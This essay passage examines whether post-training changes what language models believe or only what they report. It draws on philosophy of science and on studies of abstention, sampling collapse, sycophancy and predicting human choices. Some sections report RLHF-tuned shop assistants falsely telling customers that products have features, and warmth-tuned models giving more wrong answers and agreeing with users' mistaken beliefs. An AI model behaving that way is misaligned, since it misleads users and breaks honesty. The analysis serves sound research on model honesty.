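| Result | Any values fit | The estimate has a limited error |

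An agent given a goal might also be pursuing one of its own. Suppose the robot has been trained to be encouraging and will accept a 40-point lower chance of achieving its goal in order to bet on success. With ten tries, it switches at 4 instead of 3, and the observer concludes that it gives the door a probability between 0.36 and 0.45. With 1,000 tries, the observer's estimate would be about 0.31, close to the true 0.3. A fixed preference has less effect as the tasks get longer, because fewer cases are close enough for it to change the robot's choice. But if the preference were strong enough, the robot would bet on success every time, and the observer would learn nothing from its choices.

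This makes success much more informative than failure. A trained model that still achieves a wide range of long goals must still have a good picture of the environment, whatever else it has come to value. If it starts to fail, its picture may be worse or it may no longer be pursuing the goal, and we can't tell which from the theorem. Richens and colleagues offer a variant that recovers the agent's beliefs, whether or not they are correct. But it assumes that the agent acts nearly optimally according to those beliefs, so an observer who suspects that the agent's values have changed can't simply trust its result.

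An agent's success in one setting may also be weak evidence of the beliefs that matter in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies agents that observers know to be competent in their original environment and to be maximising a known measure of success. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments whose results also depend on the patient's blood pressure. Two causal models fit everything an observer could see, but they give different predictions for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a healthy level. Under one model, the treatments work 20% and 80% of the time for these patients. Under the other, they work 80% and 40% of the time, so the AI should make the opposite choice.

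In other examples, behaviour rules out some choices in the new setting, even if it doesn't identify a single one. Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can't infer from behaviour alone whether an AI regards its own decisions as fair or harmful. This is a serious limit for value training, which often aims at fairness and avoiding harm. Observing a wider range of situations helps. *Math for AI safety* cites a theorem by Richens and Everitt that agents that can adapt to many changes in their environment must have learned its causal structure.

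### Do scientists have to make value judgments?

Even if beliefs and values can be separated, it may be wrong to do so. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't keep values out of their work. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so scientists must decide when it is strong enough to accept or reject one. Rudner thought this depends on how serious a mistake would be. A scientist should demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

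Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them, and should leave decisions to other people. His main reason was that people can use the same hypothesis for many purposes. A batch of polio vaccine that is safe enough for animals might not be safe enough for children, so there is no single level of evidence at which a scientist should declare it safe. If the scientist reports a probability, each person can compare it with their own threshold.

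Calibration training aims at the same arrangement. There are three main objections to it.

Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that anyone who says a hypothesis has a probability of 0.95 is accepting another hypothesis, that 0.95 is the right figure, and must also decide whether the evidence for that one is good enough. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that a person can have a degree of belief without accepting any claim about it. That seems right for beliefs, but a published figure is an assertion, and somebody has to decide when the analysis behind it is good enough to publish.

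Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that scientists make decisions long before they reach a probability. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists had to judge whether slides of rat liver showed tumours, and they disagreed about borderline slides. A pathologist who counts every doubtful slide as a tumour will tend to overstate the danger, and one who counts none will tend to understate it. These judgments can therefore bias the final probability. People who label a language model's training data make similar judgments, which can bias the model's probabilities in the same way.

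Katie Steele argued in 2012 that scientists often have to express their beliefs on a coarser scale than the one they think in. When a probability is near the boundary between "likely" and "very likely", a scientist has to consider whether overstating or understating it would be worse. Language models face the same choice whenever they put a probability into words, and a model could change its wording for good moral reasons without changing its estimate.

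Douglas and Steele make a strong case that values affect how people gather evidence and report conclusions. Neither argument implies that someone who has the evidence should believe a claim more strongly because doing so would be kind. So Jeffrey's ideal remains a reasonable target for a model's probabilities, even if nobody can produce or communicate them without making some value judgments.

### When a false belief improves accuracy

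Caring only about accuracy doesn't always lead to beliefs that fit the evidence. Hilary Greaves gave several examples in *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013). In one, Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If she is certain there is a child in front of her, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out to play. If she is certain there is no child there, all ten will come out.

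Under the Brier score, the honest Emily has no penalty for the child she sees. Her best option for each of the other ten is a belief of 0.5, with a penalty of 0.25 each, so her total penalty is 2.5. If she denies the child in front of her, she can be certain and correct about the other ten, so her total penalty is the 1 she gets for that false belief. She is therefore more accurate overall if she believes something she can see is false.

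In another example, no belief is obviously correct. Bob is about to jump over a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence in it. If his confidence is x, his expected Brier penalty is x(1 − x), which is lowest when he is certain either that he will make it or that he will fall. Any level of confidence would be perfectly calibrated, so he can't use calibration to choose between them.

Most people think Emily should believe that the child she sees is there, but Greaves found that theories that tell people to maximise expected accuracy have difficulty explaining why. Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein later argued that such theories should judge a belief by how well it fits the world as it is, and give it no credit for changing the world. On their account, Emily's denial is a bad belief because there is a child in front of her, whatever the other children do.

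Scoring rules reward a model for its final score, even if its forecast helped change the outcome. This can matter when a model gives advice, though not when its forecasts have no effect on events, as with trivia questions. Suppose an applicant who hears a forecast of q has a 0.2 + 0.25q chance of getting a grant, because encouragement leads to a better application. A forecast of 0.2 would then be too low, since hearing it would raise the chance to 0.25, and only a forecast of about 0.27 would match the resulting chance. If a model gives a higher number after kindness training, the increase could therefore be partly correct, so a tester should score forecasts that the applicants haven't seen.

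### Can morality change what it is rational to believe?

Some philosophers go further than Rudner and hold that the moral stakes of a belief can affect whether it is justified, a view called moral encroachment. In a common example, the historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner at his Washington club in 1995. A woman assumed that Franklin, who was Black, worked at the club, and told him to fetch her coat. Defenders of moral encroachment say that even if most of the Black men in the building were attendants, she needed better evidence before forming a belief that would wrong him.

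The moderate form of the view is only about how much evidence someone needs before believing something outright. The woman could give a high probability to the claim that Franklin was an attendant, but she shouldn't have concluded that he was one. This has the same structure as the leak warning, because the moral seriousness of a mistake raises the threshold without changing the probability.

Sarah Moss argued in 2018 for a stronger form, in which moral considerations can also affect whether a degree of belief is justified. Critics such as Georgi Gardiner reply that ordinary standards of evidence are enough to explain what is wrong with most racist beliefs, because people who hold them often ignore relevant evidence or infer too much from a statistic. If a belief does fit the evidence, these critics can still object to how someone acts on it.

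The stronger form would matter for version B of the grant model, which gives everyone a 50% chance. If it is wrong to hold a lower estimate of someone because of their group, a developer might have a moral reason to want a model that doesn't distinguish between groups. Moral encroachment could make version B's loss of accuracy acceptable without reducing it.

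## Does a model still know what it has been trained not to say?

A model often still knows at least part of what it has been trained not to say. In several experiments, models gave better answers when researchers asked for the same information in a different form, which suggests that training had changed what the models said more than what they could work out. However, each of these tests can miss some kinds of damage. In the experiment closest to training for kindness, errors clearly rose, but the results can't show how much of the rise came from lost knowledge.

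### Removing the option to abstain

A model that answers "I don't know" may have no answer, or it may have one and not give it. One way to find out is to require the model to answer. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, using models they had trained to talk like people who doubt themselves.

The training data contained no factual questions. It consisted of about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, which GPT-4o wrote in the voice of someone who believes they are incapable. A second version of each model learned reactions to the same events from someone who believes they are capable. Wu and colleagues then tested both versions on the 817 multiple-choice questions of TruthfulQA, once with "I don't know" among the options and once without it. The first two columns of figures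 show the average probability of "I don't know" on questions that both versions got right when it wasn't an option:

| Model | "I don't know": incapable version | "I don't know": capable version | Correct without the option: incapable version | Correct without the option: capable version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, first run | 9.8% | 3.1% | 54.5% | 52.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second run | 12.1% | 4.4% | 52.0% | 53.0% |
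| Llama-3.1-8B, third run | 12.9% | 3.7% | 53.9% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.3% | 3.6% | 62.7% | 60.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 14.7% | 3.6% | 63.4% | 65.2% |

On questions they could answer, the incapable versions gave "I don't know" between 2.7 and 5.6 times as much probability as the other versions did. Without that option, the two versions' accuracy never differed by much more than two points, and the incapable version did slightly better in three of the five runs.

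A higher decision threshold would produce this pattern. If training leads a model to weigh a wrong answer three times as heavily as a right one, instead of equally, its threshold for answering rises from 50% to 75%. It then declines every question on which it gives its best answer between a 50% and 75% chance of being right, although none of its estimates has changed. When the model can't decline, the threshold no longer applies. The model picks the answer it finds most likely, and the weight it gives to mistakes doesn't affect that choice.

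Accuracy without the option to say "I don't know" therefore measures knowledge in a way that a changed threshold can't distort. But the measure is coarse, because it depends only on which answer the model treats as most likely. Suppose a model gives the right answer a 70% chance and the next best answer 20%, and training changes these to 45% and 30%. The right answer is still the most likely, so accuracy stays the same. But the model is now less sure of it, and with an unchanged threshold of 50% it would say "I don't know".

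Lower confidence of this kind is the main alternative explanation to a changed threshold, and some evidence supports it. On a scale from 1 to 9, the incapable versions stated confidence 0.7 to 2.3 points lower than the capable ones.

Results from another pair of models suggest that lower confidence isn't the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues trained one model on the reactions of someone who feels worthless and another on those of someone who feels worthy. In Qwen3-8B, the stated confidence of these two versions differed by 1.4 points, close to the 1.5 points between the incapable and capable versions. Yet the worthless version's probability of "I don't know" was only 0.8 percentage points above the worthy version's, while the incapable version's was 15.8 points above the capable version's. The contrast was weaker in the other four runs but always went the same way. If lower confidence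 were causing the abstentions, the gap in the probability of "I don't know" should have been similar for both pairs.

Copying is also unlikely to explain the effect. The phrase "I don't know" appeared in 4 of the 343 incapable reactions and in 5 of the worthless reactions, which had the smaller effect.

Wu and colleagues instead attribute the result to a belief the model has acquired about itself. A model that underestimates its own accuracy will abstain more often even if its threshold for answering hasn't changed. It would still have its knowledge of common misconceptions but would misjudge how often it is right. Abstentions alone can't show whether a model has this false belief or a higher threshold.

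The experiment also compares two trained versions with each other, not with the original model, so part of the gap may come from capable training making models less willing to abstain.

Another result supports the view that abstention can rise without any loss of knowledge. When Wu and colleagues used prompts to describe untrained models as incapable or capable, abstention differed similarly in three of the four models they tried. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't erase facts the model learned in pretraining.

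### Describing a distribution instead of sampling from it

One way to estimate a model's probabilities is to count how often it repeats an answer, but post-training can make this method nearly useless. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 separate times to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It chose A every time. When they asked it in a single request to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%.

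They measured error as total variation distance, the share of the probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Across five targets of this sort, the average distance was 0.52 when GPT-4o sampled from the distribution and 0.03 when it described the distribution.

Raising the temperature can't repair this in practice. The log-odds of A over B were 14.75, but a 70% chance of A needs log-odds of 0.85. Reaching 70% would take a temperature of about 17 (14.75 / 0.85), and OpenAI's interface allows no more than 2.

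Jang and colleagues followed the problem through the training of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters:

| Stage of training | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| After DPO | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 0.442 |

The base model was already a poor sampler, and every later stage made it worse. Because each stage starts from the previous one, the figures don't show what DPO or reinforcement learning would do alone. Further training doesn't by itself cause the problem. A Qwen2.5 base model trained on trillions more tokens without instruction tuning had a distance of 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the original base model and 0.540 for the instruction-tuned version.

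The base models' prompts included worked examples and the tuned models' prompts didn't, which could have exaggerated the difference between them. Jang and colleagues therefore ran another test, using the same prompt throughout and moving the weights step by step from the base model's values to the tuned model's. The distance still rose, from 0.236 to 0.317 for the supervised fine-tuning of OLMo-2 and from 0.198 to 0.459 for Qwen2.5.

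Nakkiran and colleagues' theory allows for the rise after supervised fine-tuning, because it covers only questions like those in the training data. Fine-tuning data probably contain few requests for a random draw.

None of this shows that the tuned models kept any knowledge, because the prompt states the distribution and a model can describe it by copying. A second experiment, on opinion surveys, is better evidence because the model has to supply the distribution itself. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions with five-point answers from Pew Research Center polls. In the sampling version, the prompts described 100 different people by age, sex, race, education, income and party. GPT-4o answered each question as each person, and the researchers pooled the answers. In the describing version, GPT-4o estimated in one request the share of the public that would give each answer.

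The average distance from the real poll results was 0.46 for sampling and 0.22 for describing. Matching the personas to the people who had answered each question didn't help (0.48). When GPT-4o answered a question 50 times as the same persona, it gave the same answer every time in 57% of cases.

A model could do this badly at sampling even with perfect knowledge. Suppose it knows that 60% of every group in the population would say yes to a yes-or-no question. If it always gives the likelier answer, all 100 personas say yes, and the pooled result is off by 0.4.

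However, describing a population and playing a person are different tasks. GPT-4o may have been trained on published poll results, so it could know the national figures and still be wrong about how particular groups answer. That would also make it more accurate when describing the population than when playing individual people.

Rewording the questions gives some evidence that this is not the full explanation. When Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the phrasing and the position of the persona in the prompt, the distance between the sampled answers and the true distribution fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Almost any extra variety would bring a collapsed distribution closer to the truth, so they also checked what the answers moved toward. In Qwen3-8B, the distance between the pooled answers and the distribution the model had described fell from 0.51 to 0.29, and the pooled answers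 ended up closer to that description than to an even spread. This suggests that some of the information in the description was also available when the model was sampled. Cox and colleagues found something similar when they paraphrased trivia questions.

The 0.22 error shows that the tuned model knows considerably more about public opinion than its sampled answers reveal. It is still a large error, since more than a fifth of the answers would have to change to match the polls. No base model took the survey test, so the result can't show whether post-training damaged the model's knowledge of public opinion.

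The collapse is more severe in some models than in others. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 every time, but GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, only 11% of the time. When a model collapses badly, its repeated answers agree far more than they would if they followed the model's own description of the distribution. An auditor who relies on repeated samples to compare such a model with its base version will tend to overstate how much the model has lost.

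### Claims that please the customer

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied training that, unlike those two experiments, rewarded a model for saying something false. It compared two small Llama models with versions that RLHF had tuned for users' immediate satisfaction. Each model acted as an assistant in an online shop and could see a table of product features. The customer could see only the prices and asked for a product with a particular feature. Before RLHF, one model told a customer that the listing for a microwave didn't clearly specify a quick-start button. Afterward, it said that all three microwaves on offer had one.

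Liang and colleagues varied whether the requested feature of the cheapest product was present, unstated or absent, and a second language model judged what the assistant had claimed. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model claimed that the product had the feature. The last column is calculated using signal detection theory, assuming the usual bell curves. The calculation starts from the rates before training and lowers the threshold for making a claim until the rate for absent features matches the rate after training.

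| Feature in the product table | Claimed before training | Claimed after training | Expected if only the threshold moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 99.7% |
| Unstated | 20.9% | 84.5% | 80.0% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 67.9% |

The smaller Llama 2 model changed by similar amounts. After training, both models still made the claim most often when the feature was present and least often when it was absent, so their answers continued to depend on the table's contents. A single lower threshold comes close to reproducing the Llama 3 figures. It overshoots by two points for features that were present, which could come from the judge misreading a few answers.

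The bell-curve calculation leaves two possibilities open. The model may have kept its estimates and become readier to say yes, or it may have come to believe that products are better than their listings suggest. To find out, Liang and colleagues asked the same models a separate multiple-choice question: does this product contain the feature, yes or no? They took the probability of the "yes" option as the model's belief. They then defined an index of indifference to truth:

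index = 1 − | r |

r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √( q(1 − q) )

Here r is the correlation between the belief and the claim, μ₁ and μ₀ are the average beliefs when the model does and doesn't claim a feature, σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and q is the share of cases in which the model makes the claim. An index near 1 means that claims are almost unrelated to beliefs, and an index near 0 means that they follow beliefs closely. A model that consistently said the opposite of what it believed would also score near 0, because the formula ignores the sign of r. The index is meant for speakers who don't care about the truth, whereas lying takes account of it.

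Training raised the index by 0.285 (95% interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model mainly stopped being committed to reporting the truth, rather than becoming confused about it.

The rise in the index doesn't by itself show that the model has become indifferent to the truth, because lowering the threshold for making a claim also raises the index. Suppose a model assigns ten products probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 of having a feature. If it claims the feature whenever the probability is above 0.5, it makes five claims and the index is 0.13. If it lowers its threshold to 0.1, it makes nine claims and the index is 0.48. That is a larger rise than the one Liang and colleagues measured. The model has become far less careful about the truth, but it isn't indifferent to it, because its beliefs still completely determine what it says.

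The index would also rise if training had scrambled the model's beliefs, since scrambled beliefs wouldn't correlate with its claims either. The index compares beliefs with claims, not with the product table, so it can't show that the beliefs stayed accurate.

The trained model made many more claims in cases where its multiple-choice answer still gave the feature a low probability. If training had made the model believe the products were better, those probabilities should have risen along with the claims. Training therefore more likely changed what the model reports, or its threshold for making a claim, than what it believes.

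The multiple-choice reading gives little evidence about facts that a model has to remember, because the product table is in the prompt. The model can look up the answer, and that ability would probably survive almost any training. The question also offers only "yes" and "no", so the model can't answer that nobody had said, which was the right answer in the cases where the trained model made false claims most often.

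The reading also comes from the same trained weights as the claims. The reward might have made "yes" more likely in both the claims and the reading, so that the reading overstates what the model believes. Or the reward might never have affected single-digit answers, in which case the reading might describe how the model answers test questions rather than what guides its answers to customers. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

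The reward seems to have encouraged false claims because people rated conversations before they knew the outcome. Liang and colleagues explain on their project page that such raters are guessing how things will turn out, so a model can get a higher rating by making the outcome sound good. In related work, they simulated the outcome before asking for the rating, and the problem shrank drastically. Training a model to satisfy customers needn't produce false claims if customers give their ratings after learning what they bought.

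### Warmth and wrong answers

The warmth experiment is the closest of the four to value training as developers practise it. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses in a warmer style without changing their meaning or facts. They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach this style to five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. The study first appeared in July 2025 under a firmer title, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, and *Nature* published the final version in April 2026.

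In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's page of the same title (2026), a user asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, but a warmer model might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response".

Ibrahim and colleagues asked the models for free-text answers to four sets of questions and used GPT-4o to grade them. Warm models had higher error rates than the originals, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, from starting rates between 4% and 35%. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages for questions with nothing added. When the user also stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

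Fine-tuning in general doesn't seem to be the cause. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm and cold texts may differ in more than warmth, but this control is stronger than most in post-training research because it keeps the method and the source conversations the same.

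Four of the five warm models also did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on grade-school maths, so a broad loss of knowledge is unlikely in those four. The smallest model's MMLU score fell by 8.6 points, and it may well have lost some knowledge.

A warm model could do well on MMLU and still have come to believe more of the misconceptions in the four main sets, because MMLU has different questions in a different form. Its questions are multiple-choice, which leaves no room for comforting anyone, while the main sets called for free text. The researchers also used less randomness in sampling for MMLU.

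The models' reactions to a user's mood are better evidence that warmth changed what they reported. When the user mentioned feeling sad, the gap in error rates between warm and original models grew from 7.4 to 11.9 points. The warm models got more of the same questions right when the user didn't mention sadness, so missing knowledge doesn't easily explain the additional errors. The errors also don't seem to come from weaker knowledge that any irrelevant sentence might disturb, because sentences expressing anger or happiness didn't widen the gap significantly, and those expressing admiration for the model narrowed it to 5.2 points.

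Ibrahim and colleagues also prompted three of the original models to be warm. This sometimes lowered accuracy too, by as much as 14 points when the user stated a wrong belief, although the effect was generally smaller and less consistent than after training. As with the prompts that described a model as incapable, no weights changed, so these errors don't reflect lost knowledge.

This doesn't explain the rise of 7.4 points on plain questions, in which the user expressed neither sadness nor an opinion. A changed threshold for answering could account for some of it, because the researchers excluded responses in which a model said it couldn't answer, except on conspiracy theories. Suppose an original model answers 80 of 100 questions, declines the 20 it is least sure about and gets 72 right, for an error rate of 10%. If a warm version answers all 100 and gets 8 of the extra 20 right, its error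 rate is 20%, although its knowledge is unchanged. This shift is the reverse of what happened to the incapable models, and requiring both versions to answer every question would rule it out.

We therefore can't tell from the study how much of the basic rise comes from altered reports and how much from altered beliefs. It has no separate measure of belief like the one Liang and colleagues took from their shop assistants. It also doesn't measure confidence, so we can't tell from its error rates whether the models lost calibration, refinement or both.

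A direct test would ask the warm and original models the same questions, both as free text and as multiple choice with no option to decline. If the warm model is vague about coughing in conversation but picks "no effect" from a list as often as the original does, the fact is still available to it and warmth has changed what it says. If it picks the myth more often, its belief has probably changed. Researchers could also check this with truth probes on its internal activations. A correct choice from a list might still be only a habit learned for exams. To count as a belief, it would also have to guide what the model does next, such as telling a user with chest pain to call an ambulance rather than cough.

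## Do models trained on approval predict what people should do instead of what they do?

Post-trained models predict people's choices worse than base models do in long games and in a large collection of psychology experiments, but better on some simple choices. Some of their errors seem to lean toward what people should do. The experiments don't show that training on approval causes these errors, because training on correct answers could have the same effect.

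### Three kinds of question

Calibration applies only to questions of fact, such as what share of weak grant applications succeed. In the grant example the answer is 20%, and anyone with enough records can check it. What share should succeed is a question of value, which no record can settle. If a model answers 40% to that question, the answer may reflect an odd view about funding, but it isn't a calibration error.

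Many ordinary requests don't specify whether the speaker means what people do or what they should do. Someone who asks about "a normal amount of television" may want the usual amount or a sensible one. A model that answers with a sensible amount has interpreted the question in the second way, and may still be able to report accurately how much people watch. If so, an evaluator would be wrong to mark the answer as a factual error.

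Questions about values can also be factual. For example, Li and colleagues trained models to predict what share of raters would prefer a response.

### Predicting players in long games

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, put a purely factual question to 120 pairs of models: what did this person do next? Each pair consisted of a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer. The main data were 10,050 decisions that people made in four kinds of game:

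- **Bargaining.** Two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round. If they never agree, both get nothing.
- **Persuasion.** In each of 20 rounds, a seller who may know whether a product is good sends a message, and a buyer decides whether to buy it.
- **Negotiation.** A buyer and a seller take turns naming a price, and either can leave to trade with someone else.
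- **Repeated matrix games.** Two players choose between two options ten times, and the payoffs depend on both choices. One of these games was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does.

Shapira and colleagues gave each model the rules and the game so far, and read its token probabilities for the possible decisions, such as "accept" and "reject". They then calculated the correlation between those probabilities and what people did. They included a pair of models for a game only if both put at least 80% of their probability on the decision words and at least one reached a correlation of 0.3.

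They repeated the comparison on two simpler kinds of choice. One was a matrix game that people played only once. The other was a choice between two lotteries, such as a 60% chance of $10 and otherwise $2, or an 80% chance of $7 and otherwise $1. For these, they compared the model's probability with the share of people who chose each option.

| Setting | Human data | Pairs in which the base model did better | Pairs in which the post-trained model did better |
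|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 decisions | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 decisions | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 decisions | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 decisions | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 2,416 games, about 93,000 decisions | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 1,001 problems, 28 to 31 people each | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in the long games. Post-trained models won by 4.1 to 1 in the one-shot games and by 2.2 to 1 on the lotteries.

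The base models' advantage was larger in bargaining than in the repeated matrix games. In bargaining, the base model's correlation was typically 0.22 higher among models with under 3 billion parameters and 0.36 higher among those with at least 14 billion. In the matrix games, the gaps were 0.04 and 0.11. The paper's significance test gives odds of less than 1 in 10⁴⁰ that the long-game result is chance, but it treats every pair as independent. Many of the models are closely related, and all were tested on the same decisions, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. It is still strong, because the base advantage appeared across all 23 model families.

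The prompt format doesn't explain the result. Post-trained models normally receive text with markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, while base models receive plain text. When both models in a pair received plain text, the base models still won by 5.0 to 1. When both received the post-trained model's chat format, the base models won by 5.3 to 1, even though they had never been trained on that format.

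Shapira and colleagues also checked whether the post-trained models had misread the task. A model given the role of a player might work out what it ought to do instead of predicting what a particular person did. If so, telling it to predict what a human would do should help. In bargaining and negotiation, the base models beat the post-trained models 101 to 5 with the standard prompt and 105 to 3 with that instruction. Describing the player as selfish barely changed the count either (100 to 6). A count of wins can't show whether the instruction narrowed the gap without changing the winner. But the instruction clearly didn't remove the problem, so an ambiguous question is not the main cause.

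### What the reversal rules out

The post-trained models did better than the base models on one-shot games and lotteries, so post-training can't have destroyed knowledge about people in every setting. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training pulls predictions toward norms, which makes them more accurate when people follow the norm and less accurate when they don't.

The reward formula from earlier shows how this could work. Suppose 60% of players punish an opponent who has cheated them, and a base model correctly gives punishment a probability of 0.6. If raters disapprove of revenge, training might lower the log-odds by 1, which reduces the probability to 0.36. Now suppose 85% of people choose the better of two lotteries, but the base model gives that choice a probability of only 0.7. Raising the log-odds by 1 brings the probability to 0.86, so here a shift of the same size makes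 the prediction more accurate.

The long games contain a smaller version of the reversal. In the first round, before the players have any history with each other, post-trained models won 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8. Of the first-round results, only the one in bargaining is clear, since chance alone would often produce splits like the other two. Still, the base models' large advantage appears only once there is a history to respond to.

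Post-training might instead make a model better at analysing a short, fully stated problem and worse at following how a long exchange changes a person's behaviour. That would produce the same wins and losses, including those in the first round, without a pull toward norms. The near-certain probabilities that post-training often produces, described in the previous section, are a less likely cause. Other things being equal, they would lower correlations with single decisions and with the share of people choosing an option by the same proportion, so they wouldn't change which model wins.

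To distinguish the effect of a norm from a change in skill, researchers could look for long games in which people follow the norm and short ones in which they don't. They could also check the direction of the errors. If raters' approval is responsible, post-trained models should expect too much forgiveness after a betrayal. Correlation can't be used to check this, because it stays the same when 20 points are added to every prediction. For the same reason, the base models' wins don't show that their probabilities were calibrated.

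It is also unclear which norm shifts the predictions of post-trained models. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters reward answers that are cooperative, fair and socially appropriate. But in the one-shot games they measured closeness to Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The average correlation with the equilibrium was 0.41 for post-trained models, 0.28 for base models and 0.62 for people's own choices. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, which a rater who rewards cooperation would be unlikely to approve of. The result therefore fits a shift toward textbook answers better than a shift toward cooperative ones. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that such games are common in training text and that post-training may reinforce the textbook solution.

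### A larger test without the reversal

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) came closest to a replication in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They collected transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses, and tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. They scored each model by its average logarithmic penalty on people's actual responses. This is a proper score, so it also penalises miscalibration, which a correlation does not measure.

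Post-training made the fit worse for nearly every model. The average drop was 0.11 standard deviations for models tuned to follow instructions, 0.14 for those trained to reason and 0.07 for those trained to handle images. These effects are small, since researchers conventionally call even 0.2 small, but they have grown. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the drop increased from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

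The loss appeared in every domain of experiment, so this study found no wins like those on one-shot games and lotteries. Both findings can be right because they are based on different scores. Suppose 30% of people choose the first gamble in one lottery and 70% choose it in another. A model that predicts 5% and 95% correlates perfectly with people's choices. But its average logarithmic penalty is 0.93, worse than the 0.69 it would get by predicting 50% both times. A post-trained model could therefore be better at telling which gamble is more popular and still score worse because its probabilities are too extreme.

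Binz and colleagues found that the models' most probable answers matched people's responses less often after post-training. If post-training had only made the probabilities more extreme, those answers would have stayed the same and matched as often as before, so extreme probabilities can't be the whole explanation.

The losses were largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that people reason with shortcuts and biases, that base models learn these from human text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. If so, a model could get worse at predicting people's mistakes by learning not to make them, even without being trained on approval. The models trained to reason had the largest losses on average, which fits this explanation.

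Further training can also improve the fit. Centaur, a model that researchers fine-tuned on people's responses in some of these experiments, predicted behaviour in new experiments better by 0.28 standard deviations. The effect of training therefore depends on its target, and a developer who wants a model of people as they are can train for that. By contrast, adding details about the participant to the prompt, such as age, nationality and education, changed the fit by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction.

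### Between the average and the ideal

An older experiment on GPT-4 used questions that leave open whether they ask for a fact or an ideal. *Exploring Value Biases* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) asked GPT-4 for the average and the ideal amount of various things, such as hours of television in a day. A separate prompt asked for the first number that came to mind. For comparison, the paper reprints results from Bear and colleagues (2020), who had asked people similar questions.

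| Quantity | GPT-4: average | GPT-4: ideal | GPT-4: first number | People: average | People: ideal | People: first number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of TV in a day | 3.36 | 1.85 | 3.25 | 3.38 | 1.63 | 2.87 |
| Sugary drinks in a week | 6.53 | 0 | 5.70 | 9.17 | 2.41 | 5.91 |
| Calories in a day | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.7 | 2,226 | 1,900 | 1,859 |

For 24 of 36 quantities, GPT-4's first number was on the ideal side of its average (p = 0.033). Sivaprasad and colleagues conclude that its answers mix what is likely with what is good.

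This result is not good evidence of a pull toward the ideal. GPT-4 gave a number close to 3 for most of the quantities, whatever the question was, including an impossibly low 3.7 for calories eaten a day. For many of the quantities, the average is well above 3 and the ideal is lower, often zero, so an answer of 3 falls on the ideal side of the average. A program that always printed 3 would have fallen on that side for 26 of the 36 quantities, compared with 24 for GPT-4. The result looks more like the pattern Jang and colleagues found when they asked models for random numbers.

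A second experiment avoids this problem by using an invented hobby called "glubbing". Each prompt listed the weekly glubbing hours of 100 people, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45, and gave each person a grade. In one version, the prompt described glubbing as healthy and gave the best grades to the longest hours. In another, it described glubbing as harmful and gave the best grades to the shortest hours. GPT-4 reported the average accurately in both versions, but its first number averaged 46.7 when glubbing was good and 36.5 when it was bad. Its first number did not shift significantly when the grades were missing or random.

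Here the same model answered the factual question correctly but gave a value-laden answer to the open one. Its estimate of the average was still accurate, which a tester could have learned only by asking both questions. The shift was also uneven, at about 2 hours up and 8 hours down, and the prompt supplied the values.

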